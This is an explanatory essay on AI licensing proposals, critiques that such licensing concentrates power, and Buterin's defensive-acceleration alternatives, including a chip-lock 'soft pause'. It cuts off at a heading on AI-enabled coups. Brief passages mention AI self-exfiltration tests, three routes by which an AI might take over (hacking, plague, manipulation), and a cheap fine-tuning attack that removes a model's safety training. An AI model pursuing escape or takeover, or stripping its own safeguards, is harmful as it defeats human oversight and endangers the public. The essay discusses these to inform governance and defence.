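# AI Licensing and the Concentration of Power

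## What AI licensing means and why critics say it concentrates power

AI licensing requires companies to get permission from a public authority before they train or release certain AI models. The main proposals apply only to frontier models, which are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. Supporters favor licensing because they expect some future models to make severe harm possible, for example by helping an amateur build a biological weapon, and they doubt that fines or lawsuits afterwards would be much of a remedy. Critics say that the officials who grant licenses and the few companies that hold them would end up controlling a technology that nearly everyone else depends on.

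Governments already license many kinds of dangerous work. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) cites air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, where a firm typically gets permission before it starts, reports to the government regularly and follows safety rules for as long as it operates. Unlike an airliner, an AI model is something people can use for almost anything, and much of the dispute over licensing comes from that difference.

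### A license and its alternatives

Unlike other rules, a license requirement makes an activity unlawful until officials approve it, so a company that hears nothing from them has to wait. For example, a drug maker cannot sell a new medicine until it has gone through the required testing and won approval. Under the other tools proposed for AI, a company may proceed without a response from officials.

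Registration puts a company on an official list, as when US firms with publicly traded stock register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Notification means reporting a particular activity. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which called for reports on next-generation models and large computing clusters. Developers could continue training after reporting. Disclosure means releasing information regularly, like the annual and quarterly financial reports that the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires. In an audit, an outsider checks the company's work. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, arranged a small voluntary check of this kind before releasing its GPT-4 model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had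 tested whether the model could carry out certain actions on its own.

Liability works through the courts after somebody is hurt. At a hearing in May 2023, Senator Lindsey Graham remarked that if a ladder fails, the buyer can sue the people who made it (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). An emergency stop order comes closest to a license, because officials can use it to take a model off the market. A product recall is a familiar example, and at the same hearing the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked for an agency with authority to recall AI systems after release. Unlike a license, though, a stop order leaves the model available until officials act.

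People who write about licensing often use these words more loosely. Altman's written testimony asked for "licensing or registration requirements." Smith describes a licensing system as one in which developers register with a government body and then follow its rules. As Anderljung and colleagues note, the SEC can revoke a registration, which effectively ends public trading in the company's stock, so registration there has some of the force of a license. The feature to look for in any proposal is an official's power to refuse. A law that requires only audits and disclosure gives no one that power, though it may still cost small companies more than they can easily pay.

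### Where in a model's life a license can apply

Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, divides the making of a frontier model into three stages: assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it. A government could require a license at any stage, and different companies would need licenses at different stages. In his example, the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, Microsoft would need a license for the data centers it owns. OpenAI would need a development license to train a model there and another license to offer the finished model to customers. According to The Northlines, Microsoft suggested a similar design in its blueprint for India, where companies would get licenses to deploy models for permitted uses, and only in a licensed data center.

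Three separate licenses are only one option. A single license, issued before training starts, could carry conditions that apply through release. Or the government could license deployment alone and refuse any developer that had trained its model carelessly. Lawmakers also have to choose between licensing the company, as they do with banks, and licensing each model, as they do with drugs. If every new model needs its own approval, officials get a new chance to refuse a developer with each release.

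Deployment licenses are more familiar, but Anderljung and colleagues give several reasons to regulate training as well. Thieves can steal a model, or insiders can leak it, before its release. Developers also use models internally and let paid testers try them well before public release, and some models may never go on general sale. There are precedents for regulating this early. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before anyone flies them, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, vet the people with access and accept inspections.

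Who needs a license also depends on where lawmakers set the threshold. At the hearing, Altman said the easiest test would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, but he would prefer to test capabilities, such as whether a model could help create novel biological agents. Axios reported in July 2023 that Microsoft took a similar view and proposed using computing power until capability tests were ready. Experts objected that more computing power does not necessarily mean more risk. The choice of threshold also affects the concentration of power. As algorithms improve, developers need less computing power to reach a given level of capability, so a fixed capability threshold covers more developers every year, while a threshold that moves with the frontier covers only the few most advanced developers.

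### The proposals of 2023

The idea reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, when Altman appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Graham noted that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from a commission, and asked whether AI tools should be licensed too. Altman said yes. According to the U.S. Senate record, he proposed safety tests, independent audits, and a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the license. One test would check whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet. He wanted these measures in place for the approach of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities, and did not think the models of 2023 called for them. Marcus preferred the example of the Food and Drug Administration, where the applicant has to make a case that the benefits outweigh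 the harms. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both men. She wanted existing agencies to enforce rules on particular uses of AI, and conceded only that some tools might need a license.

Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) appeared nine days later and included licensing for the most powerful models. Anderljung and colleagues published their paper in July. Its 24 listed authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and think-tank researchers, though being listed did not imply agreement with every claim. The paper contains the most careful version of the safety argument, which has three parts. First, dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers may not notice them. Second, once a model is in wide use, nobody has a reliable way to keep people from misusing it. Third, models spread. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access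 to the trained parameters of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. A penalty may therefore come only after the harm is done and the model can no longer be recalled. Even so, Anderljung and colleagues held that licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and that imposing it on the systems available at the time could be excessive.

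This argument is about dangers that are severe and hard to reverse. If a harm appears slowly and a company can undo it by switching the model off, a stop order would work as well as a license and leave officials with less power. And if developers can't reliably see a dangerous capability before release, it isn't obvious that a government examiner will. Smith admitted in January 2024 that the science of evaluating AI models was in its infancy and that leading developers still discovered new capabilities after deployment. He proposed making licenses conditional on repeated testing, during training and after release, and spending heavily on better tests.

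Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, turned the idea into a legislative outline on 8 September 2023. Their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* proposed an independent oversight body to license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. The body could audit applicants, and people harmed by an AI system could sue the company, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The plan also included disclosure requirements. A year later, AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed the framework as a proposal.

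The political mood was shifting by May 2025, when Altman returned to the Senate and called prior government approval of models "disastrous" (Tech Brew, 2025). He now wanted regulation that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). In 2026 US officials nevertheless began approving model releases. This is an example of de facto licensing, in which developers wait for permission that no law requires.

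### The critics' claim, link by link

Some of the people who proposed licenses stated the objection to them quite plainly. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that a licensing regime could centralize power in the licensed companies, and that the power to constrain frontier models had real potential for abuse by narrow political interests or authoritarian regimes. Marcus, minutes after endorsing an agency, warned of rules so burdensome that "only the big players can do it". Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher, built a whole essay on the political danger that same summer. When critics say that licensing concentrates power and that this cancels its benefits, they are making four claims in a row:

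1. Licensing reduces the number of frontier developers, or freezes it.
2. It gives the licensees and the licensing body discretionary control over the technology.
3. They will abuse that control.
4. The resulting harm offsets the safety gain.

Critics say licensing would reduce the number of developers by creating a barrier to entry, since newcomers would have to meet requirements that established firms have already met or can meet more easily. Altman himself warned of burdens that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company couldn't. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, would also be hard to license, because a license seems to require a single party responsible for the model. Axios found people worried that licensing would hurt these models first. But critics have to show that licensing itself would reduce the number of developers, and Altman told Senator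 Cory Booker that only a relatively small number of companies would build leading-edge models in any case. If he was right, licensing would hardly change how many companies build these models, though it could still determine which ones do. He also saw some benefit in having few developers, because the government would have fewer companies to watch.

How much discretion a licensing official has depends on how the law words the test. An official who must license anyone who passes a fixed examination has little to decide, while a vague standard leaves more to the official's judgment. In 2023 nobody had a fixed examination for frontier models. Anderljung and colleagues said that their own definition was too imprecise for legal use, and they warned that regulators might expand the list of dangerous capabilities over time. Graham liked the power to revoke licenses because a company could "actually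 be taken out of business", but the same power worries critics. Licensed companies would also have discretion over who gets access to their models and how the models answer. Marcus described the danger as technocracy combined with oligarchy, with a few companies influencing what people believe.

A licensing body's control could be abused through regulatory capture, where the body comes to serve the companies it regulates, or through political capture, where officeholders use its powers to reward allies or punish critics. The remedies that Anderljung and colleagues list, such as staff rotation and waiting periods before former regulators may work for industry, are aimed at the companies' influence and are less help against a politician. Blumenthal warned at the hearing that the companies' scientists would easily outmaneuver an agency without money and scientific expertise. He is probably right,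 but a well-funded expert agency that could stand up to OpenAI is also a better tool for an official who means to misuse it.

The harms of licensing offset its safety benefits if the abuse it adds is at least as great as the harm it prevents. This comparison should include only abuse that companies and governments would not commit without licensing, and only harm that audits, liability and stop orders would not prevent.

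A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. Anderljung and colleagues, like Marcus, took the risks of reduced competition and abuse seriously but still thought licensing worth pursuing, because they judged that the models were dangerous enough to justify it and that the risks of abuse could be remedied. Someone who thinks frontier models pose no special danger can oppose licensing on cost alone, without predicting any abuse. IBM made this kind of practical objection in its July 2023 submission to the White House, arguing that licensing would be an enormous obstacle for a complicated industry. Officials would have discretion even if there were many developers, since an agency that licensed a hundred companies could still threaten each of them.

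### Corporate power and state power

"Concentration of power" can also refer to power held by a few companies or by the state. Booker called it terrifying how few companies affect so many lives, while others fear the state more. Anderljung and colleagues describe the transfer of power from private actors to accountable governments as a significant aim of regulation, so a license that works as intended may reduce corporate concentration while increasing the state's power.

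Suppose a licensing body can revoke the license of a dominant developer that shuts out its rivals. This power loosens the company's hold on the market, but officials could also threaten to use it over something unrelated, such as how the company's chatbot answers questions about an election. Or suppose the government subsidizes smaller developers' compliance costs, as Anderljung and colleagues suggest. More companies can then compete at the frontier, but all of them need the government's permission to stay there.

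Hawley told Axios that AI could transfer a huge amount of power to corporations that were already too powerful, but he still supported a license if the requirements were light enough for small firms to meet. A critic who mainly fears the government would ask for different changes, perhaps fixed tests and court approval before a license could be revoked, even if those changes left the largest companies as powerful as before.

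## The decentralist argument against licensing

Some critics oppose licensing because they believe a powerful technology is safer when many people have it. Jeremy Howard set out this view in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay that began as a critical review of the paper by Anderljung and colleagues. His argument is mostly political theory about what happens to a society when a few people hold a tool that the rest can't have.

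### Howard's argument from unequal access

Howard argues that nobody can build a general-purpose tool that is impossible to misuse. Anyone with a computer can email a blackmail threat, for example. A regulator who insists on safe models will therefore have to keep the models themselves from the public and allow only a supervised service, such as the chat window through which OpenAI offers GPT-4. People inside the company still have the whole model and can fine-tune it (train it further on new data), study its internal workings and edit its weights (its trained parameters). They can also use it to build the next model, so Howard expects their lead over everyone else to grow.

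Licensing would then decide who gets full access, and Howard thinks the board that grants the licenses might be "the most powerful group in the world". Everyone else would have a strong motive to get around the restrictions. Governments and large companies could train their own models, which he estimated would cost about $100 million for one like GPT-4. Criminals could bribe or blackmail an employee and copy the weights. Ambitious people could seek jobs at the licensed companies or in the departments that supervise them. The richest or least scrupulous people would end up with full access, while law-abiding people would have only the restricted service. Howard calls this gap unsustainable and says history shows that only violence can undo such differences in power.

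His argument applies only if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. If progress stalls, he thinks licensing would lead to some regulatory capture that society could live with. Supporters of licensing can't easily dismiss this premise, since many of them support licensing because they expect AI to become that powerful.

The essay's title refers to the Enlightenment. Howard writes that for most of history, societies kept education and power for a small elite and relied on them for protection. Then people began to ask what would happen if everyone had schooling and a vote. Opponents such as the French philosopher Joseph de Maistre thought man "too wicked to be free", and Howard finds the same assumption in proposals to keep AI models from the public. He also cites research on "elite panic", the tendency of people in authority to expect the public to behave badly in a disaster.

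Howard distinguishes defending society from empowering society to defend itself. A licensing body defends society by keeping a dangerous tool out of the wrong hands. If the tool is open to everyone, security researchers and biologists outside the big companies can use it to find threats and prepare for them. He points to open-source software, which skeptics once thought was a crazy idea but which runs most of the internet. He would still regulate risky uses of AI, such as in medicine, and secure the equipment an attacker might need, such as a benchtop DNA printer.

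### Narayanan and Kapoor's version

Howard drew on the work of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that a license requirement would fail even at its own purpose. Malicious developers would ignore it, so the government would have to monitor data centers for large training runs, which gets harder as training gets cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, and they estimated that Falcon, one of the best open language models of 2023, cost less than $1 million to train. They thought licensing would gain a few years at most.

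Narayanan and Kapoor also expected harm from having only a few providers. If thousands of apps run on the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit it in all of them. Employers that use the same screening tool could all reject the same job applicant. The providers would set the bounds of acceptable speech by deciding what their chatbots may discuss, and their chatbots' opinions could influence a great many people. But thousands of apps already relied on GPT-3.5 at the time, so some of this harm would occur without licensing.

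The claim that licensing is infeasible is in some tension with the claim that it would concentrate power, and Howard's essay has the same tension. If training soon becomes too cheap to police, the licensed companies won't keep their exclusive position for long. If licensing does keep everyone else out, then it is feasible. Critics can answer that the law would bind honest developers and miss the others, which seems plausible for a while. But that harm would last some years, whereas Howard warns of a division that may be impossible to reverse.

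In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor extended the criticism from licensing to "nonproliferation", meaning any policy that limits who can obtain powerful AI, including export controls and bans on open-weight models. They object that such policies depend on a single barrier, which fails once somebody leaks a model's weights or finds a cheaper way to train one. By then, society may have neglected its other defenses.

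Decentralists prefer resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it, whatever its source. For example, a government that restricts access to dangerous biological materials is better protected against terrorists, whether they learned from a chatbot or a textbook. Other measures include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to use AI. The programmer Vitalik Buterin has developed this last idea into a broader program.

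Narayanan and Kapoor also object on grounds that don't depend on consequences. They think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they count the belief in catastrophic AI risk as one of these. The principle is attractive, but governments often regulate hazards that experts disagree about, so its defenders need to explain how much disagreement should rule out regulation.

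Most resilience measures would help whatever AI turns out to be, but Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the essay that promoting open models could make a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, harder to control. Their case for openness is therefore strongest if AI remains a fairly ordinary technology, while Howard's is strongest if AI becomes immensely powerful and still does what its users want. A critic of licensing can't simply combine the two arguments, because they are strongest under different assumptions about AI.

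Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify restricting what companies release. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that haven't happened yet, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for them, and bypasses the normal processes of government. By this test, a licensing body that Congress created would be less extraordinary than one the president set up by decree. But Kapoor and Narayanan expect the restrictions to escalate, because each advance in AI gives officials a reason to ask for more. They want supporters of licensing to say where they would stop. They cite encryption as a precedent. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer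 who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption.

Kapoor and Narayanan allow that restricting access might help in the short run, though they think open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They also say governments have done so little about resilience because it takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and the US federal government is bad at all of this. That is a problem for their own proposal, because a license that officials enforce may protect people better than a resilience program that Congress never funds.

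### What weights are worth when computing is scarce

The access-gap premise assumes that a person who has the weights has most of what the company has. But running a large model takes a lot of hardware, which few places have. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in clusters of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and China about 15 percent. Only 30 countries have public cloud centers that offer GPUs. Gomes, who advises a regional government in Brazil, sees this as a reason to publish weights, because organizations that could never train a model can adapt a small one to run on an ordinary server. Those organizations would be better off, but a small model on an ordinary server falls far short of the "full power of AI" that Howard wants everyone to have.

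The difference could grow. Newer models give better answers when they compute for longer on each question, and Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considers what would follow if most progress came this way. Anyone who downloaded a model would have to pay for that computing, so open weights would bring less benefit and less danger. Stolen weights would also be worth less to the thief. People with more money could buy better answers, and OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for access to the version that used the most compute. The gap between rich and poor users would persist even if every developer published its weights. Ord is less sure of the effects if companies spend the extra computing on training.

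*Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) examines 7,681 accepted code contributions to llama.cpp, a free program for running language models on one's own computer, from March 2023 to March 2026. Individual volunteers' share of the contributions fell from about 65 percent in the first months to about 30 percent by 2026, as companies and the core team took on more of the work. In February 2026 the founders joined Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. Lee and colleagues conclude that more people can now use models, but that chip makers and distributors have gained control over what it takes to run them. Counts of code contributions measure engineering effort and can't show by themselves who has power over whom, but the study suggests that publishing weights shifts some dependence to chip makers and distributors.

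Weights do give people independence from the developer. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts its own model can monitor users, limit or revoke their access, and shut the model down, but it can do none of this with a downloaded copy. The paper presents this as a reason to keep the most capable models closed, but Howard could cite the same powers as what he fears. If a newspaper runs its own copy of a model, neither the developer nor an official pressuring the developer can cut it off. The access-gap premise is therefore more convincing as a claim about independence than about equal capability. A company can narrow the capability gap without publishing the weights, for example by letting customers fine-tune a hosted model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists as a middle option.

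Scarce hardware also makes licensing easier to enforce. In 2023 Howard thought volunteers could train large models together over the internet, perhaps on gaming computers. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) still says only that small actors could train capable models if somebody can divide the work into pieces that suit consumer machines. Until then, regulators can look for large clusters, which are hard to hide and use chips from few suppliers. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their proposal partly depends on training remaining expensive.

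### Attackers, defenders and exceptions to openness

Howard argues that most people are not malicious, so universal access would lead to far more use of AI for protection than for attack. This doesn't settle the matter if a single attacker can do enormous damage. Much depends on how quickly defenders can respond, and software is a case that favors them. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that tools far better than an unaided person at finding software flaws have been free for years, and that defenders benefited more than attackers because they have deeper access to their own systems. Even so, 15-year-olds could once bring down major shopping sites, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI-assisted attacks to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

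Biological attacks look harder to defend against than cyberattacks, because a software company can send out a fix in days while a new vaccine takes months to make and distribute. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can start guarding those now. This is a good argument for guarding them, but it doesn't show that it is safe to release a more helpful model before those safeguards are in place.

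Closed models have weaknesses too. Gomes describes an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service to undo a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. But a company can fix such a weakness in a model it hosts.

Anderljung and colleagues listed the balance between offense and defense among their main uncertainties. They also suggested using safe frontier models selectively for defense. A license could help society defend itself by requiring developers to give hospitals and software companies access before the general public, but officials would then be choosing the defenders.

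Cullen O'Keefe, a lead author of that paper, has defended it against Howard. He says it acknowledged each of Howard's major points, though he agrees it should have said more about centralization. He still thinks there is a good case for some forms of licensing. He supports a presumption in favor of publishing models, with exceptions, and thinks many open-source advocates are too attached to one method of distributing power. By his account, when he and his colleagues asked Howard whether he would still publish a system that turned out to be more like an atomic bomb than like voting, Howard answered that AI is not like an atomic bomb. O'Keefe objects that this doesn't address what to do if Howard is wrong. The objection is fair, because the comparison with voting works only if no single person can do very much harm with what everyone receives.

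Defenders of the open-source position answer that centralization should be the main subject of AI regulation and deserves more than a paragraph in a list of limitations. Some who want power spread widely also grant that the danger is real. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, recalls that there were actual Soviet spies in the McCarthy period and actual terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed National Security Agency surveillance, but argues that the loss of freedom still wasn't worth it. Whether this holds for AI depends on how bad the worst misuse could be, which brings the dispute back to O'Keefe's question.

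Political theory can show that licensing has a drawback even when every official means well, because the power will still be there when other people hold office. It can also support the view that those who want to restrict a technology should have to justify the restriction. Theory alone can't determine how large the drawback is, which depends on whether licensing would leave fewer developers than the price of training already does, how often officials have abused similar powers, and whether defenders really gain more than attackers from wide access. Howard's claim about violence also needs evidence, and the history of the vote, his own example, is mixed. Britain went from a small minority of men voting in 1832 to nearly all adults in 1928 through a series of Acts of Parliament.

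## Defensive acceleration as an alternative to licensing

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, distrusts licensing for much the same reason as Howard, but he doubts that giving everyone access to AI is enough to keep people safe. He sees advanced AI as a new kind of mind that could overtake human abilities and, at worst, kill everyone. He also fears that governments could use AI to analyze surveillance data and robots to fight, which would let a tiny elite repress a whole country without anyone else's cooperation.

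His program, d/acc (short for defensive acceleration, though the "d" also stands for decentralized, democratic and differential), is meant to reduce both dangers. He introduced it in an essay on techno-optimism in November 2023. A little over a year later, in *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) added two regulatory proposals that he would support if dangerous AI were only a few years away.

### Technologies that favor defense

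Buterin sorts technologies by whether they make it easier to attack people or to protect them. He admits the sorting is rough. Nuclear weapons favor attackers, for example, while nuclear power favors neither side. But it gives donors and governments a way to choose what to speed up. Oxford researchers had already described the principle in 2022 as "differential technology development".

Buterin also thinks that free societies do best where defense is easy, citing Switzerland and Zomia, a highland region of Asia where people long lived outside any state. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he contrasted trading islands, which tend to value freedom, with the Mongolian steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered. When attack is easy, he expects people to fight until the strongest party rules, or until someone gains power by offering protection and never gives it back. A few favorable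 examples don't establish a general law, but if he is right, better defenses would also weaken the case for having a licensing body at all.

Many of the defenses Buterin has in mind are mundane. In a story set in 2042, he imagines a new virus reaching a city where most buildings already filter their air. Residents download an update that lets their pocket air testers detect the virus, and they put on a mask when the tester beeps. Within weeks, any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from open-source instructions. An epidemic shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other, and several modest measures can achieve this together. If each person would otherwise infect three others, and filters halve that number and masks cut the rest by 40 percent, it falls to 0.9 without anyone being ordered to stay at home.

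Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, is a defense against false claims. Users write short corrections to other people's posts, and the software displays those that people across the political spectrum approve. A single faction can't get a note displayed just by outvoting everyone else. X's staff don't choose individual notes, but the company still runs the software, so it remains a central controller.

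A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to prove that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. A website could use one to check that an account belongs to a citizen with a passport, and that the citizen has only one account, without learning who the person is. This would make it harder to flood a debate with fake accounts, and nobody would need to keep a database of everyone's identity.

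It is less clear who would pay for this work. Buterin concedes that avoiding central control also rules out many ordinary business models, and that the leading projects in vaccines and several other defensive fields are proprietary. He has been designing ways to fund open alternatives. In his latest design, human jurors compare a small sample of projects, and competing AI models extend their judgments to the rest. This might be a good way to divide money among projects, but it doesn't raise the money.

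### Against a single trusted developer

In 2023, some people worried about AI proposed that a single multinational consortium build the most advanced systems. Buterin objected that if the consortium succeeded, it would be well on its way to becoming a world government. He had also just watched OpenAI's board, which was supposed to be a check on the company, try to fire Sam Altman. Its five members acted on secret information and wouldn't explain themselves until employees threatened to leave in large numbers. Buterin wrote that he saw too many plans to save the world by giving a few people extreme and opaque power and hoping they would use it wisely.

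Buterin ran nine small online polls asking whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years for everyone or monopolized by a single company, government or international body. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. Buterin concluded that licensing proposals had met popular resistance because people didn't want anyone to monopolize something so powerful. The polls are weak evidence for this. People who answer a cryptocurrency founder's polls are unlikely to be representative of the public, and the polls asked about a monopoly, while a licensing system might have several licensees.

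Unlike many decentralists, Buterin doesn't expect competition among many developers to solve the problem either. Ethereum's community has worked for years to keep any one program from dominating its network, and only that deliberate effort brought the share of the most popular program, Prysm, from above 70 percent to under 45 percent. He expects the balance to be even less stable with AI, because a system that can improve itself may pull far ahead of the others. He wondered whether the public might prefer an outright ban on extremely advanced AI, combined with a rule that developers publish the models that remain legal. Such a ban would restrict developers more than licensing does, but it would give none of them a privileged position.

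### Liability

The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people who expect human-level AI within about three years and superintelligence three years after that. They argued that this schedule leaves no time to build the defenses, so governments also have to slow down the dangerous work. He replied by asking what regulation he would support if the risk were high and perhaps five years away.

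He had two worries about regulation in general. The first was that rules written for current technology can soon become outdated. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and he had defended it against the charge that it threatened open source. But the Chinese company DeepSeek later trained a leading model for a reported $6 million, and newer systems such as OpenAI's o1 moved much of the cost from training to use. His second worry was that militaries are the most likely to cause a catastrophe with superintelligence, yet governments usually exempt them from safety rules.

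Liability partly avoids the first problem, because a court can award damages for harm regardless of how much the technology cost to build. Buterin would start by making users liable, since they decide what the AI does. Customers who might have to pay damages for an AI's actions would want one that does what they ask and nothing else, so developers would have a reason to build tools instead of independent agents. Companies would also have less reason to spy on their customers or to keep models closed.

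Many users couldn't pay for a serious harm they caused, so he would extend liability to developers and to deployers, the companies that offer a model as a service. This works less well for open-weight models, but he expects the most powerful models to be closed. He describes the principle as a tax on control, because a company owes the public something only if it keeps control of its model.

His most unusual suggestion is to make people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A laboratory whose DNA-making machine was hijacked would owe damages, so it would have a reason to secure the machine beforehand. This would push many organizations to improve their defenses without a central plan.

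Liability can't make a company pay more than it has. A company worth $10 billion could cover only 1 percent of $1 trillion in damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the disasters that licensing is meant to prevent. Moving liability from users to developers raises this limit but doesn't remove it, and nobody could sue after a disaster that killed everyone. Liability can also concentrate an industry, because a large cloud company can survive a judgment that would ruin a small laboratory. Buterin himself warns against applying it everywhere, since small innovators benefit from not having to fear lawsuits, and he grants that it doesn't solve the problem of militaries. Liability looks better suited to moderate harms that a court can trace, such as a fraud or a break-in at one company.

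### The soft pause

If liability isn't enough, Buterin would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years. Governments would do this at a critical moment, for example after signs that an AI close to superintelligence was starting to act dangerously. He thinks a year of "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. One way to prepare is to register AI hardware and verify its location, but he prefers a cryptographic method.

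Manufacturers would put a secure chip into industrial AI hardware, but not into laptops or other consumer devices. Three major international bodies, at least one of them with no ties to a military, would each hold a secret digital signing key. The hardware would need a new signature from each body every week and would stop if any were missing. The signatures wouldn't be specific to a machine, so the same three would work on all of them.

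This design takes away the power to favor particular firms. An official who grants ordinary licenses can approve Google and turn down a smaller rival. The three signatories would decide each week only whether everyone may continue, so they couldn't reward an ally or exempt an army. Buterin contrasts this with a shutdown ordered by law, to which officials could gradually add exemptions. The weekly signatures are still a kind of permission, but no firm would hold its own license.

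All this depends on the signatures being public. Three bodies that wanted to favor one country could announce a pause and then privately send that country the signatures. As a remedy, Buterin mentions that the hardware could require proof that the signatures have appeared on a blockchain, a public record that anyone can read. He presents this as optional, but without it the "all or nothing" property depends on the signatories' honesty.

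The chip makers would need watching too. A manufacturer could leave the lock out of hardware meant for its own government, or build in a secret way around it. Buterin proposes random inspections, which might work in commercial data centers. An army seems less likely to let foreign inspectors open its machines, and armies are the users he worries about most. Having only a few suppliers makes the plan practical, but the plan also depends on those suppliers being trustworthy.

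He doesn't say which bodies should sign. Since all three signatures are necessary, any one body could stop industrial AI everywhere, and a government that controlled one could threaten to do so. Carrying out the threat would also stop that government's own AI, which should discourage casual use. Keeping the machines running during a pause would be harder, because a government would need all three signatures and a single honest body could refuse. If only two signatures were required, one captured body could no longer stop everything, but two could keep the machines running. Someone would also have to be able to replace a lost key, and whoever had that power could matter more than the signatories.

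A pause would also affect companies unequally. The remaining 1 to 10 percent of computing power might belong to a country with a large stock of chips made before the locks existed. A startup that rents all its computing power could lose access to all of it, while an older company kept working on its own unlocked machines.

Even so, the plan gives officials much less room for favoritism than an export control or an ordinary license. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that the United States should race to a decisive lead and then more or less force China to accept limits on its hardware. Buterin thinks this risks combining the dangers of a race with those of centralization, and would rather limit everyone equally. Equal limits would require rival governments to agree in advance, which may be the hardest part of the plan.

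### Whether defense can keep up

Buterin calls both proposals, liability and a pause, temporary stopgaps, and estimates that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. He replies to people who think defense is too slow that the two measures would give people time to finish building it, and that present-day AI can speed up the work. He lists three ways an AI might take over, by hacking computers, releasing a plague or manipulating people, and people are already building defenses against each.

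One reader of the 2023 essay pointed out that the problems it cites as successfully repaired, such as smog, acid rain and ozone depletion, had lasted for years before people solved them. With superintelligence there might be only one try. The soft pause is a partial answer, if the warning signs come early enough and the signatories believe them. A superintelligent AI might also find a fourth way to take over. The program is more convincing as protection against people misusing somewhat better tools than against an AI far more capable than the defenders.

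Buterin has kept to this position as AI has advanced. Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026) quotes a post from that February in which he again asked for "choosing a positive direction" over undifferentiated acceleration. Later that year he answered the writer Scott Alexander, who supports a global pause but doubts it will happen. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks that many of the futures that turn out well will not include a pause. In those futures it helps to have companies that take the danger seriously, so Alexander opposes telling their employees to quit.

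Buterin's reply concerns a fallback called Plan C. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he describes it as a plan for one supposedly safe company to take a decisive lead, halt its rivals worldwide, make its AI safe in private and share the gains afterward. He objects that several companies could adopt the same plan. Each would then see the others as a danger, and a race among people who all claimed to be protecting the public would leave a narrow coalition of executives and officials in charge. His objection is a serious problem for any plan that depends on a trusted leader, but it doesn't answer Alexander's worry about what to do if governments never agree to a pause.

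His alternative includes spreading defensive AI tools widely, so that no organization has a decisive advantage. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he also suggests physically splitting a model's weights across several jurisdictions, so that no one organization can easily control the complete set. Like the three signatures, this would make control depend on several parties. But he is also sympathetic to developers who publish their weights, and splitting a model's weights can't limit who controls them once they are public. The two ideas are compatible only if governments split the most dangerous models and let developers publish the rest, which would require someone to decide which models are too dangerous to publish.

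## Whether fewer developers make coups and nationalization easier

Howard and Buterin both assume that a country with many AI developers is harder to take over than a country with one or two. Whether they are right depends on how a takeover would work. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes several ways a small group could seize power with advanced AI. Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, so research on this question is mostly theory and simple models. A takeover is harder with many developers in some of these models and harder with few in others.

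### How AI could replace a coup's supporters

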